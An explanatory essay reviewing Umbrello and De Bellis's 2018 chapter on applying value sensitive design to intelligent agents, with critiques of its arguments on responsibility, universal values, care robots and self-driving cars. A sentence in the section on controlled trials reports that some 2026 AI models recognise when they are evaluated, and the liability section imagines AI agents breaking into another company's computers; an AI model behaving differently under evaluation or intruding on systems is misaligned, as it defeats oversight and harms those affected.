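# Steven Umbrello and Angelo De Bellis on Value Sensitive Design for Intelligent Agents

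## The chapter and the design method it proposes

In *A Value-Sensitive Design Approach to Intelligent Agents* (2018), Steven Umbrello and Angelo F. De Bellis propose that developers of artificially intelligent systems adopt value sensitive design (VSD), a method from the study of human-computer interaction. Designers who follow it ask from the outset whom a technology will affect and what those people care about, and they use the answers to shape the product. The sixteen-page book chapter introduces the method and sketches how it might work for machines that decide and act somewhat independently of their makers.

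Umbrello was then managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a non-profit in Boston, and a researcher at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies threats to civilisation as a whole. According to the Bruno Kessler Foundation's *Steven Umbrello*, a staff profile from an Italian research centre, he held the second post as a junior associate and worked mainly on nanotechnology, particularly manufacturing objects with atomic precision. De Bellis was a technical communicator and independent researcher who gave the University of Edinburgh as an affiliation. Soon afterwards, Umbrello, Torres and De Bellis (2019) argued in *The Future of War* that only autonomous weapons with ethical rules in their code should replace human soldiers. Umbrello also kept working with VSD, and 4TU's *Steven Umbrello*, a profile from the federation of Dutch technical universities,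 lists later papers that apply it to care robots for the elderly and to principles for socially beneficial AI.

The chapter is the 26th of 28 in Yampolskiy (2018), *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security* (pages 395 to 410), a collection that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, edited for CRC Press. Umbrello and De Bellis posted a preprint in January 2018, some months before the book came out. The mathematical statistician Olle Häggström, who contributed another chapter, explains in Häggström (2018), *An essential collection on AI safety and security*, that the first 11 chapters had already appeared between 2000 and 2017 and the other 17 were new. The reprints are grouped under the heading "Concerns of Luminaries" and include Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" and Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives". Umbrello and De Bellis's chapter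 is in the second part, "Responses of Scholars", near chapters on military AI and on whether a safe machine should reason from consequences or from duties.

### Intelligent agents and value alignment

Umbrello and De Bellis use "intelligent agent" to mean, roughly, a system that takes in information about its surroundings, decides, and acts with some autonomy. They give no formal definition, but their examples include self-driving vehicles, military robots, smart home devices, care robots, and software that analyses large bodies of data, so an agent doesn't need a physical body. They concede that many of these systems were still rudimentary in 2018, but they think designers should worry now because they expect human supervision to shrink as autonomy grows. It is hard for any single method to cover such a broad class, since a smart home device and a military robot have few hazards in common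 and their designers answer to few of the same people.

Value alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit human values. It involves deciding which values those are and getting the system to act on them, including in situations its makers did not foresee. Other contributors to the volume address the problem directly. Michaël Trazzi (2018), in *Book review AI safety and security*, summarises a chapter by Nate Soares on systems that would learn from labelled examples how to classify outcomes, and one by Mahendra Prasad on whose values should influence an AI and how to measure them. Umbrello and De Bellis mention value alignment without defining it, and remark that it becomes more pressing as agents meet new environments, act on people's behalf and deal with other agents that follow different design principles. They offer a procedure for the people who design agents,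 but no algorithm by which an agent could itself learn or weigh values.

### How value sensitive design works

Batya Friedman, now a professor at the University of Washington, pioneered Value Sensitive Design (VSD) in the 1990s, according to *About VSD* on the method's website. Umbrello and De Bellis rely most on a later and fuller account, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (2006), which Friedman, Kahn and Borning wrote so that other researchers could criticise the method and build on it. The 2006 paper defines VSD as an approach that takes human values into account throughout the design process in a "principled and comprehensive manner". A value is whatever a person or group considers important in life. The method leaves room for personal tastes but emphasises values with moral weight, such as privacy, fairness and human welfare. Friedman and colleagues distinguish these from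 usability, because a system may be reliable and easy to learn and still intrude on people's privacy.

Umbrello and De Bellis start from the premise that technology is not value-neutral. Friedman and colleagues say more exactly that the features designed into a technology make some values easier to realise and others harder, while its actual use depends on its users' goals. For example, an online calendar that shows everyone's appointments in detail helps an organisation hold its staff to account and makes privacy difficult, though it forces neither result. If this view is right, a design team can influence which values are realised but cannot guarantee that they will be.

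Friedman and colleagues also hold that some values are universal, although cultures express them differently, and that others are specific to a culture. They present the claim of universality as an empirical proposition drawn from psychology and anthropology. The more abstractly one describes a value, the more universal it will look. Umbrello and De Bellis count attention to universal values among the four features of VSD that matter most to them, but they admit that its philosophical grounding is "highly contentious".

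Stakeholders are the people whose values count in the design. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are all the others affected by its use, and designers often forget them. Friedman and colleagues cite computerised medical records, which were designed for hospitals, insurers, doctors and nurses with too little regard for the privacy of patients, who never use the system. Umbrello and De Bellis instead list patients as direct stakeholders, alongside designers and users, and give corporations and the general public as examples of indirect ones. Under the 2006 definition, the classification depends on whether a person or organisation interacts with the particular system or its output, so a patient whom a care robot lifts out of bed is a direct stakeholder, while one whose file is held in a hospital database is an indirect one. Because almost anyone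 could count as an indirect stakeholder, Friedman and colleagues advise designers to give priority to people who are strongly affected and to large groups that are somewhat affected.

Value sensitive design consists of three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, the team asks who the stakeholders are, which values are at stake and how to trade them off when they compete. It also draws on the philosophical literature to define each value, because a team that has not decided what it means by "trust" or "privacy" cannot tell whether a design supports it. In an empirical investigation, the team studies how people understand a value, how they rank it against others, and whether they do what they say they do. Umbrello and De Bellis emphasize "quantifiable measures" here, but Friedman and colleagues accept the whole range of social-science methods, including interviews and observation.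 In a technical investigation, the team examines how an existing technical mechanism helps or hinders a value, or designs a new mechanism to support one.

### Cookies and informed consent

An early project on web browsers shows how the three fit together. A cookie is a small piece of data that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. Around 2000, according to US Federal Trade Commission figures that Friedman and colleagues cite, 59% of the websites that collected personally identifying information did so without telling users or asking for their consent. In a Harris poll of the same year, 88% of users wanted sites to ask for consent.

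Friedman and several co-workers began with the concept of informed consent, which they broke into five criteria, drawing on the Belmont Report, a set of ethical guidelines for research on human subjects. To be informed, a person must be told the likely benefits and harms (disclosure) and understand what they have been told (comprehension). To consent, they must be free from coercion or control (voluntariness), have the mental, emotional and physical capacity to choose (competence), and have a clear opportunity to accept or decline, with the right to withdraw later (agreement).

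Millett, Friedman and Felten (2001), in *Cookies and web browser design*, used these criteria to assess how Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer had changed over five years, starting in 1995. They found improvement but also six remaining problems. For example, in 1999, as in 1995, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie by default without telling the user. Where browsers did give information, they left out the potential harms and benefits of accepting a particular cookie, which the disclosure criterion requires them to state. The team then redesigned Mozilla, the open-source version of Netscape's browser. They added a sidebar that listed each cookie as a site set it, in red if it came from a third party and in green otherwise. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie.

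In the empirical step, the team evaluated the new design while they could still alter it, and found a problem that the original analysis of consent had missed. People who receive many requests about trivial matters grow numb to them and start to accept or refuse by rote, so they may give too little attention to a request that matters. A browser could therefore undermine consent by asking for it too often. The team added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its definition of informed consent, so the finding changed the project's original concept as well as the software. Friedman and colleagues call the method "iterative and integrative" because a result in any of the investigations can reopen the others, so a team does not simply complete them one after another.

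Umbrello and De Bellis retell the case to illustrate the gap between what people ask for and what they do. Users want control over cookies, but some skip past the prompt to keep browsing. The case is encouraging but modest evidence for the larger proposal. Friedman and colleagues describe it as an early proof of concept. The team included the method's founder, worked on one function of one kind of program, and knew from the start which value it cared about. Designers of a self-driving car or a care robot would have to handle many values at once, in a product that keeps making decisions after its release.

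### The thesis and its hedges

Umbrello and De Bellis are more cautious about VSD than their title might suggest. They argue that intelligent agents are developing quickly and that careless design could do serious harm, so designers need a way to consider values early instead of assigning blame after a failure. VSD already exists, takes in the interests of everyone affected, and can work alongside designers' existing engineering practices, so it "may provide the most appropriate starting framework". They grant in the abstract that it "may turn out to be a less-than-optimal design methodology", and in the introduction that future research may support another approach or a combination of existing ones.

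The hedging is not quite consistent. In the introduction, Umbrello and De Bellis also call VSD an "undeniable candidate" and present it as the best fit for their idea of an "all-encompassing" method. Later they write that VSD does not seek to be all-encompassing and that designers should harmonise it with the current practices of their field. The later statement suits the chapter better. To show that VSD was the *most* appropriate place to start, they would have had to compare it with its competitors at some length. They name four (participatory, universal, user-centred and inclusive design) but spend only a few sentences on how VSD differs from them. Their argument can support only the weaker claim that VSD is a reasonable place to start, which needs no such comparison.

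The abstract oddly describes VSD as "a novel design methodology". The method was about two decades old by 2018, as Umbrello and De Bellis knew. They credit it to Friedman, cite a 1996 article of hers, and refer designers to twenty years of literature on its applications. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) later called it "an established method" that had "more recently" reached artificial intelligence.

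The proposal to apply VSD to intelligent agents as a general class was new in 2018, though it had partial precedents. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe had adapted VSD to care robots in 2013, and Umbrello and De Bellis take one of their main examples from that work. In the same year Friedman wrote about the method for the proceedings of a conference on autonomous agents. Umbrello and De Bellis judged that nobody had yet applied VSD to the design of intelligent agents or adjusted it precisely for that purpose. They did not do so themselves, as they built no agent and interviewed no stakeholders. They describe their treatment as "far from conclusive or exhaustive" and say that the most important research, on how VSD could join the working practices of the people who develop such systems, is still to come.

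## Why the authors want values considered before anything goes wrong

People who discuss machines that act on their own soon ask who is responsible if something goes wrong. Umbrello and De Bellis think this question usually comes too late. They would rather ask how to guide the technology so that it does not lead to disaster in the first place. They do not set out their argument in numbered steps, but it amounts to this:

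1. Technology is not value-neutral.
2. Deciding who is responsible after harm has occurred does not protect people well enough.
3. Designers can foresee at least some harms and design against them.
4. VSD helps them do this better than rival methods would.
5. So designers of intelligent agents should adopt VSD.

Friedman and colleagues give an example of how a technical choice can favour a value. The developers of UrbanSim, which simulates how a city's land use and transport might change, wanted it to be fair to people who walk as well as to people who drive. To model walking, they had to divide the city more finely than they would have for cars alone. A coarser model would have favoured drivers, even if nobody had meant it to, because planners could not have used it to compare proposals for walkable neighbourhoods. The premise that technical choices can favour values is therefore hard to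 dispute, but the other premises are more open to doubt.

### Doorn's three perspectives on responsibility

Umbrello and De Bellis argue against assigning responsibility after the event, relying on a 2012 article by Neelke Doorn, who trained as a civil engineer and a philosopher. A slightly different version is a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *Moral Responsibility in R&D Networks* (2011). In that chapter, Doorn compares three perspectives from which people assign responsibility for technology. Umbrello and De Bellis discuss two of them.

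From a merit-based perspective, people are responsible for an outcome if they deserve praise or blame for it. Doorn lists five conditions for blame: the person was a competent agent, acted freely, knew or could have known what would happen, helped cause it, and broke some norm. Umbrello and De Bellis object that fear of blame will keep developers from creative but risky work. They also think this approach confuses causal responsibility, which may be a matter of luck, with moral responsibility.

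The charge of confusion is hard to sustain against Doorn's version, because causing the harm is only one of her five conditions for blame, and the other four separate blame from bad luck. Her own objection is the problem of many hands, in which many people contribute to an outcome but perhaps none of them individually meets the conditions for blame. Her example is a new kind of sewage reactor, which researchers, consultants and a water board scaled up from a three-litre laboratory model to an outdoor pilot plant. The treated water might have contained unwanted substances that no law yet regulated. The future users thought the researchers should look into this, but most of the researchers left it to a stage of the project for which they were not responsible. If the substances had harmed anyone, the researchers would have caused the gap in knowledge, but the producers and users would have caused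 the harm itself. Umbrello and De Bellis come close to this problem when they ask how many of the professionals behind an intelligent agent should be liable, and that question is the stronger part of their objection.

The rights-based perspective starts from people's right to be protected from the consequences of others' actions. Its first part is strict liability, under which whoever causes damage must repair it or pay for it, even if they were not at fault. Its second is informed consent, under which nobody may expose people to a risk without their agreement. Umbrello and De Bellis object that a majority of users could veto a technology, and that developers might then bribe the objectors.

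Doorn's worry about vetoes goes further, since she thinks a single affected person could block a project. She writes about monetary compensation and does not mention bribery. The compensation may be indirect, such as a new theatre for a city that accepts a nuclear plant, and she objects that it gives developers no reason to make the technology itself safer. This objection is stronger than the charge of bribery, which is the wrong word because a resident who bargains over a risk to her own health betrays no duty to anyone. The complaint that responsibility is an afterthought does not fit informed consent either, since consent comes before the harm. Umbrello and De Bellis partly concede this when they allow that one could call the rights-based approach proactive.

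They leave out the consequentialist perspective, in which one assigns responsibility wherever this will best solve the problem, often before any harm has occurred. Ethicists who worked alongside the sewage engineers took this approach. They pointed out that nobody was taking responsibility for the emissions, and the consultancy and the university then applied for money to study them. Doorn considers this perspective the most powerful of the three for shaping a technology. She adds that fairness still matters, partly because people may carry out a duty less carefully if they think it is unfair to give it to them.

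The omission weakens the argument. Umbrello and De Bellis present VSD as an alternative to assigning responsibility, but on the consequentialist view a team that looks for harms in advance is already exercising responsibility. Designers can use VSD to find out which values are at stake, but the proposal also needs a step at which a particular person takes charge of a particular risk, and Umbrello and De Bellis describe none. The reactor's developers knew they lacked information about the emissions, but each group left the matter to another.

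### Liability when prevention fails

Umbrello and De Bellis admit that designers who use VSD cannot account for every consequence. If a care robot injures a patient despite its designers' best efforts, the patient will still want to know who must pay for the treatment, and designers cannot settle that by using better methods. Blame is also less backward-looking than Umbrello and De Bellis suggest. Doorn imagines an engineer who knowingly leaves a fatal flaw in a product when a similar design without it was easily available. Most people would blame the engineer for neglecting a duty of care that applied well before anyone died.

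The prospect of liability can encourage people to meet that duty. Doorn notes that organisations pay higher insurance rates for bad design, which gives them a reason to design better. But she suspects the same pressure makes them too cautious about radically new technology.

Umbrello and De Bellis are right, however, that fear of liability can do harm, and Doorn's thesis opens with a better example than any of theirs. In 1982 a crew in Texas was raising a television antenna in sections when baskets attached to the last section got in the way of the lifting cables. The manufacturer had let a crew remove such baskets on an earlier job and had been liable when they were not put back properly. This time it refused permission. It also refused to review the crew's makeshift solution, because it might be liable if it commented and something went wrong. The crew's firm had underestimated the stress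 on the bolts by a factor of seven. The bolts failed, and five people died. Whether liability helps prevent accidents seems to depend on what people can be held liable for. If the manufacturer had risked more by refusing the review than by doing it, it might have checked the calculation.

Courts may also have to look at the design stage when they decide who is liable. Suppose a developer's AI agents broke into another company's computers, and the company sued, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The court would have to ask which risks the developer could have anticipated and what it did about them. Umbrello and De Bellis want designers to ask much the same questions before anything goes wrong.

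### Four claimed advantages and the rival methods

Umbrello and De Bellis pick out four of the eight qualities of VSD that Friedman and colleagues list. VSD is proactive. It applies in many settings besides workplaces, including schools, homes, shops and online communities. It covers a wide range of stakeholders, and it pays attention to universally held values. They say these qualities set VSD apart from other design methods and, by extension, from the merit-based and rights-based accounts of responsibility.

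Comparing Value Sensitive Design with accounts of responsibility is awkward, because a design method and a theory of liability have different purposes. Friedman and colleagues counted the range of settings Value Sensitive Design covers as an advantage over an older field of computing research that dealt mainly with the workplace. That range isn't an advantage over liability law, which also applies in homes and on roads.

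Umbrello and De Bellis write that VSD "doesn't exclude certain parties just because their needs are not in the majority", and add "like the Inclusive Design methodology". This could mean either that inclusive design excludes those parties or that it includes them too. The second reading makes more sense, since inclusive designers try to make products that as many people as possible can use, and a book on the subject that Umbrello and De Bellis cite is subtitled "Design for the Whole Population". They also cite an article whose title combines VSD and inclusive design.

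In participatory design, the people who will use a system help to design it. Friedman and colleagues say that this tradition builds democratic values into its practice, and that VSD covers other moral values too. They also refer readers to participatory design for ways of equalising power between groups. Participatory design may even be better than VSD at this, because a VSD team could study people's values thoroughly and still give them no say in the final decision. Umbrello's later preprint *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design* groups participatory design with universal and inclusive design as methods that tend to emphasise functional values such as user-friendliness, which does not fit well with Friedman and colleagues' description. None of these authors reports a trial comparing different methods on the same problem, so the claim that VSD does better remains untested. A team could also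 combine the methods.

### Are any values universal?

Universality is the most disputed of the four advantages. Friedman and colleagues illustrate it with privacy. Inuit who live together in an igloo have no separate rooms, but they follow conventions that give them some privacy. Umbrello and De Bellis leave it to future research whether different cultures share such core values, but they want designers to begin with "a concrete stance" on which values are universal.

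Even if researchers established that every culture values privacy, it would not follow that designers ought to protect it, since facts do not logically entail values, as Friedman and colleagues say themselves. The designer of a care robot still would not know whether it may record video in a patient's bedroom, because cultures differ over such details. Umbrello and De Bellis also take "universal" to mean "stakeholder sensitive", but a value shared by everyone affected by one product may be local.

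Umbrello soon gave more attention to the opposing view. *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach* (Umbrello, 2019) still works with objective values that do not vary with context or culture, but it also reports a case for intersubjective values, which depend on agreement between people. It attributes that case to Umbrello's earlier article, *The moral psychology of value sensitive design* (2018), and lists the assumption of universality among VSD's limitations.

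For the 2019 paper, Umbrello read the 223 written reports and 57 oral testimonies that a House of Lords committee on AI had collected. Twelve values recurred among academics, non-profit organisations, government bodies and companies. Transparency had the widest support, with 146 reports. Umbrello acknowledges that the witnesses were experts and that the study is tied to one society, so it cannot establish that any value is universal. But the overlap gave Umbrello a starting point for cooperation between these groups, which may be enough for a design team.

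In *Imaginative Value Sensitive Design*, Umbrello argues that VSD's universal values rest on "contentious foundations". As an alternative, he draws on the philosopher Mark Johnson, who holds that people learn moral concepts such as harm and justice from typical cases and use their imagination to extend them to less typical ones. Moral rules work well enough for typical cases, but new technologies often present designers with less typical ones. In *From Subjectivity to Objectivity*, Umbrello explores another basis for VSD in the philosophy of Bernard Lonergan. The argument for early design does not depend on any of these theories. If no value is universal, VSD loses one of its four claimed advantages, but designers can still foresee harms to the people their product will affect.

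### How values enter an early design

Designers sometimes find it hard to put a value into practice when a product is still an idea. In *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*, Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) asked 18 professional designers to invent an AI product that would help people in their own line of work. Each designer chose one value from a list of ten, spent 20 minutes developing an idea with tools such as ChatGPT, and then gave an interview.

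Efficiency was the value the designers chose most often. Sixteen of the 18 struggled to turn their value into something concrete, and the researchers saw 13 defer to the AI tool's suggestions because these sounded technically expert and seemed to suit the chosen value. Some of the results fit poorly with that value. For example, one designer who had chosen autonomy sketched a tool that checks other designers' work against set standards, with no visible way for them to override it. The researchers think the AI tools' built-in bias towards efficiency helped make it the most popular value. This is plausible, but the designers chose their values before they started using the tools, and no comparison group worked without the tools.

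The designers were better at recognising harm than at describing what success would look like. One sensed that the AI's proposals gave users only the appearance of choice, but could not explain exactly why. This gives some support to the premise that designers can foresee harms. It also suggests that a list of universal values is a poor place to start. Friedman and colleagues advise designers to list the benefits and harms for each group of stakeholders first, and only then to work out which values these involve. Sinlapanuntakul and colleagues stress that the study was not a test of VSD, because each designer worked alone with a single value in a single session and did not have to analyse stakeholders.

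Recognising a harm does not prevent it unless someone acts. In *This is Just a Prototype*, an earlier interview study of software developers in start-up-like settings, the developers felt responsible mainly for fixing bugs and meeting project goals. They raised ethical concerns as the interviews went on, but they considered them irrelevant during development and did not change how they worked. Like the engineers in Doorn's sewage project, they could see a possible problem but did not think it was their job to solve it.

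## The three investigations applied to an intelligent agent

Umbrello and De Bellis rely mainly on two examples, a care robot and a self-driving car, to show how VSD might work for an intelligent agent. The care robot, which they take from van Wynsberghe, helps an elderly person with daily tasks. They describe this example in a few sentences and leave out several steps that a real team would have to take.

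### Deciding what the agent ought to do

Umbrello and De Bellis begin the conceptual investigation by asking what it means to be moral, and whether an artificial agent should follow human morality or have its own. They turn to the philosopher Keith Abney, who wrote a chapter in *Robot ethics* (Lin, Abney and Bekey, 2012). Abney distinguishes three things people may mean by robot ethics: the ethics of the people who make, own and use robots, the principles that designers put into them, and the ethics that a robot would adopt if it could think for itself.

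Suppose a care robot gives a patient medicine she has refused. In the first sense, the question is whether the manufacturer or the nurse acted wrongly. In the second, it is whether the robot broke a rule in its program, which it can do without understanding the rule. In the third, it is whether the robot itself is to blame, which makes sense only if it could have reasoned about the refusal and chosen differently.

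Umbrello and De Bellis think designers must supply the moral programming as long as agents cannot make conscious decisions as people do. VSD therefore guides how designers act and produces the principles they build into the agent. But Umbrello and De Bellis later suggest that if agents had rights and responsibilities like ours, it might not make sense to measure everything the agents do, as one would with a tool. This suggestion is odd, because the more freely a machine decides, the more reason its designers have to observe it, whatever its moral status.

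The care robot's designers at first believe that it must ask the user's permission for every small task. Umbrello and De Bellis do not say why, but a plausible reason is respect for the user's autonomy, since a person who needs help to get dressed should still decide when and how. A fuller investigation would also cover other stakeholders, such as a daughter who wants to know that her mother has taken her pills, and establish whether "permission" means agreement to each act or to a whole routine.

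### Rules and counteridenticals

A team might try to write its answers down as rules. Umbrello and De Bellis accept that an agent needs firm dos and don'ts, much as a young child does, but they warn that a finite set of conditional instructions turns into "a complicated mess of logic". For example, the rule "ask before touching the user" fails when the user is unconscious on the floor. The designers can add an exception for emergencies, but then they have to define an emergency in terms that the robot's sensors can detect, and a sleeping user may look much the same as an unconscious one.

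They also consider counteridenticals, conditional sentences that imagine one individual as another, such as "If I were you, I would apologise". They cite "Bringsjord (2016)" for the idea, but the preprint's reference list has no such entry. The source is almost certainly *Deontic Counteridenticals and the Design of Ethically Correct Intelligent Agents* ("deontic" means having to do with duty), by Bringsjord, Ghosh and Payne-Joyce. The three researchers hoped that a machine could learn its duties quickly from a well-behaved colleague. If the machine saw the colleague refrain from some action, it would reason that it would be obliged to refrain in the colleague's place, and so it would refrain too.

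Bringsjord and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated world with three agents, each caring for a terminally ill patient. They had programmed the first to believe that it must never kill, and it gave its patient a pill to treat the illness. The second accepted voluntary euthanasia and gave a lethal dose. The third believed that people may treat their bodies as they please, as long as the aim is self-preservation. A user told the third agent that if it were the second, it would have given the lethal dose. A theorem-proving program compared the two agents' beliefs and found a contradiction, so the third agent did nothing. The user then told it that if it were the first agent, it would have given the medicine. This time the program found no contradiction, and the agent gave the medicine.

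Agents X and Y fail to match when X believes *m*, Y believes *n*, and the two beliefs together imply a contradiction (*m* ∧ *n* → ⊥). If X and Y match, X is obliged to do what the user says Y would have done. Because matching requires only that beliefs not contradict each other, an agent with no relevant beliefs would match both of its colleagues, and would be obliged to give the medicine or the lethal dose depending on which colleague the user mentioned.

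Umbrello and De Bellis object instead that programmers who rely on counteridenticals alone will miss some situations, and they think empirical investigations can fill the gaps. They also write that counteridenticals can help agents do what they ought to do, avoid what they ought not to do, and sometimes do more than anyone expects of them. Bringsjord and colleagues describe this behavior as the goal of their laboratory's older method, which uses formal logic to work out an agent's duties. They expected that method to succeed eventually but found it laborious, and they offered counteridenticals as a possible short cut.

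The demonstration contains a better argument for VSD. The programmers had already given each agent its philosophy. An agent could copy a colleague's conduct, but nothing in the procedure showed whether the colleague had the right values. Somebody still had to choose those values, which VSD is meant to help with. A team could use VSD and counteridenticals together.

### A car that cannot simply obey the rules

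Umbrello and De Bellis use the self-driving car to show that a team can agree on a value and still not know what to build. The designers may decide that safety matters most and make a car that strictly follows the rules of the road. Tests on real roads may then suggest that a car is safer if it drives more like a person. Umbrello and De Bellis think the car's logic may have to balance following rules, maximising utility and assessing risk.

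Following rules and maximising utility can lead a car to act differently. Suppose a parked van blocks the lane and a solid line forbids overtaking. A car that only followed rules would wait, perhaps for an hour. One that only maximised utility would cross the line once the time saved outweighed the expected harm, and it might accept a small chance of hitting a cyclist. The designers could forbid it to cross whenever the chance of a collision exceeds some limit, but they would have to choose the limit.

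Umbrello and De Bellis cite "Dogan et al. (2016)" for the view that moral decisions should rest on a limited amount of data. This source, also missing from the reference list, is evidently *Ethics in the design of automated vehicles*, by Dogan, Chatila and colleagues, which sets out the plan for AVEthics, a French research project. Dogan and colleagues contrast general principles, meant for many different situations, with a case-based approach, in which a car is sensitive to the few values that matter in the situation at hand. They prefer the case-based approach but doubt that it can work without general principles. They point out that a car cannot choose to hit a dog instead of a cyclist unless it has the rule that a human life is worth more than a dog's. Umbrello and De Bellis likewise suggest combining hard traffic laws with judgement about cases.

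In their plan, Dogan and colleagues describe two clusters of public values, one concerned with the collective good and the other with individual interests, that affect whether people will accept automated vehicles. Umbrello and De Bellis also misread this part of the plan, describing the two clusters as the driving force behind the vehicles' behaviour. Dogan and colleagues cite a survey in which drivers approved of cars that minimise casualties in unavoidable accidents, even at the expense of the people inside. But they want to give a car that carries people a special "self" value in its calculations, because its passengers may not share an ethics of self-sacrifice. Designers need an empirical investigation to find out whether people would accept, in a car they were riding in, what they approve of in a survey.

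AVEthics had a philosophical part, a robotics part and a psychological part, which correspond closely to VSD's conceptual, technical and empirical investigations. Its plan does not mention VSD, but its results suggest what combining the three can produce. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) presented them in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* as "Ethical Valence Theory", a strategy for cars that cannot avoid harming someone. They designed it to fit several moral positions and did not try to establish which one is right. Most of the same team went further in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2023), where they questioned whether "artificial moral agent" is a fitting term for such cars and proposed a strategy that uses only pre-defined measures of risk.

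### Measuring conduct and calculating good

The care robot's designers soon find that its constant requests get in the way of its help and frustrate the user. Umbrello and De Bellis say that the team should then record how both the robot and its users behave, but they do not describe such a study. A team that logged every request for a month might find that users nearly always agree to have the curtains opened but often refuse help with washing. The team would also have to ask users about their answers, because it could not tell from the log whether someone who says yes to everything is content or is answering by rote, as people did with cookies.

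Umbrello and De Bellis also suggest measuring the benefits an agent brings to the field it works in, its users' quality of life, and whether people accept it as a moral being or dismiss it as software in a metal and plastic shell. They would also measure how consistently the agent keeps to the ethical behaviour laid down in the conceptual investigation. This last measure comes closest to a test of safety, but it works only if the team has described the behaviour precisely. It is much easier to check whether a robot asks before it touches someone than whether it "respects the user's autonomy".

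Despite their interest in measurement, Umbrello and De Bellis doubt that anyone can calculate moral good. They first cite Abney, who calls working out the utility of every possible action "an impossible demand". They also mention the frame problem, roughly the difficulty of telling a logic-based system what an action leaves unchanged. Finally, they think that love, devotion and honour do not convert well into numbers, that one person's good may not be compatible with another's, and that what is good for an intelligent agent may not be good for a human.

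The argument from Abney is the weakest of these, because a machine, like a person, can choose a decent option without examining every alternative. The worries about numbers and disagreement are more serious, but they also count against parts of the proposal. A car cannot balance utility against rules unless someone has assigned numbers to the outcomes, and a team that measures quality of life must decide what the score includes.

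Dogan and colleagues plan to give each kind of thing on the road a numerical value that the car's control software can use, because an ethical decision has to end up as a speed, a braking force or a turn of the steering wheel. The software must also allow for the possibility that the car may misidentify what it sees or that its manoeuvre may not go as planned. They expect manufacturers and insurers to want a record of how the car reached its decision. Such a record would at least let other people see which values the designers had chosen and dispute them.

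### Form, redesign and controlled trials

In the technical investigation, the team decides what form the agent should take. Umbrello and De Bellis mention a robot body, software alone, and a system spread over several household devices, and they note that the team may have to reopen the other two investigations if the form changes. In elderly care, for example, a robot with arms could fetch a pill that a voice assistant can only remind someone to take, but it would also introduce the risk of knocking the person over.

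Umbrello and De Bellis imply that the designers would change the robot that asks too often, but they do not say how. Suppose the new version asked once for permission to do routine jobs, such as opening the curtains each morning, but still asked every time before touching the user. The user could withdraw the general permission whenever she liked. The robot would interrupt her less, and she would keep control over the help she most often refuses. But the team would now have to consider whether a user with dementia remembers giving the general permission and, if she does not, whether it still counts, which is again a conceptual question.

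Umbrello and De Bellis want the team to build its findings into the agent, test the agent in safe, controlled settings that imitate real ones, and then correct any problems found in testing when it makes the next version. Such a trial could show quite well whether the new robot annoys people less. It would reveal less about rare accidents, because a team can stage only the situations it has thought of. Some AI models released in 2026 also show signs of recognising when they are being evaluated, so their good behaviour in a controlled trial is weaker evidence of how they will behave outside it.

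### What settles a conflict between values

Umbrello and De Bellis later return to the care robot to discuss trade-offs between capability, efficiency and safety. A capable robot has the strength, articulation and intelligence to give each patient a high standard of care, and a safe one does not harm the patient. They describe the conflict only in general terms. Suppose the robot is strong enough to lift a heavy patient out of bed, and therefore strong enough to injure one. If the designers limit its force, heavier patients will have to wait for a nurse. The designers can estimate from trials how many injuries to expect at each limit, and they can ask patients how much they mind waiting. They still have to decide how much risk of injury to accept in order to get patients out of bed on time.

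This is a case of moral overload, in which a design cannot fully satisfy all the important values at stake. Umbrello and De Bellis say a design method should be able to "swiftly adapt" to moral overload, and they recommend VSD partly for its flexibility. For the care robot, they say designers need a moral basis for their trade-offs, and they offer VSD as a transparent way to find one. Transparency is useful because it lets other people challenge the choice. But they give no rule for choosing, and a flexible method could lead one team to the strong robot and another to the weak one.

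Van de Wal, Dirksen and colleagues (2026), in *The Need for Deployment Norms in Value Sensitive Data-Sharing Infrastructures*, find three limits of this kind in earlier criticism of VSD. First, VSD has no ethical commitment from which a team could determine when a value creates a binding duty or which value ranks higher. Second, it relies on agreement among stakeholders, which can show what people value but cannot justify letting one value override another. If most residents of a nursing home preferred the stronger care robot, for example, it would not follow that the frailest should accept a greater risk of injury. Third, VSD has no systematic method for resolving conflicts.

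Van de Wal and colleagues address a narrower subject than intelligent agents. They ask whether VSD can guide governments that want to combine data held by different organisations, for example transport and environmental records for a low-emission zone. They reviewed literature and did not observe any design teams. They began with 94 publications on VSD and based their final analysis on fourteen papers, some of them about governance more generally. Governments also have to justify their decisions to the public in a way that a robot manufacturer may not. But the third limit, their worry that a system can fix a disputed priority in place, does not depend on government or data. It also applies to a care robot, whose force limit would determine in advance how it treats every patient.

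Defenders of VSD can reply that it was never meant to settle such conflicts. Van de Wal and colleagues cite Hendry, Friedman and Ballard, who describe it as a formative framework, not an ethical theory that prescribes answers. Designers use it to discover and describe the values at stake, but need something else to rank them. The critics largely agree, since they see the missing rule as a limit of the method's scope, not a defect, and still consider VSD necessary. They call for standards to justify decisions about deployment but leave the details to future research. The reply is a fair defence of VSD, but it does not help Umbrello and De Bellis much, because they recommended the method partly as a way to cope with moral overload.

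Designers can sometimes resolve a conflict between values by inventing something. In *A Methodology for Ethics-by-Design AI Systems*, Muhlenbach (2020) recommends that they first draw up an "ethical matrix", a table with a row for each group of stakeholders and a column for each value, and then look for a solution that respects all the values. One of his examples is a music service for independent artists. Listeners want recommendations they will like, while lesser-known musicians want a chance to be heard, so the service recommends music that is somewhat unfamiliar, but not too unfamiliar. A fan of trip hop might hear dub or acid house, but not hard rock. Muhlenbach calls this a compromise between diversity and usefulness, so the conflict is milder but still there. Listeners who dislike the result can ask for more familiar music, and a bad recommendation wastes a few minutes of their time.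 A care robot's designers might look for a similar solution, such as a padded sling that spreads the patient's weight, but they could not leave patients to find the right setting by trial and error.

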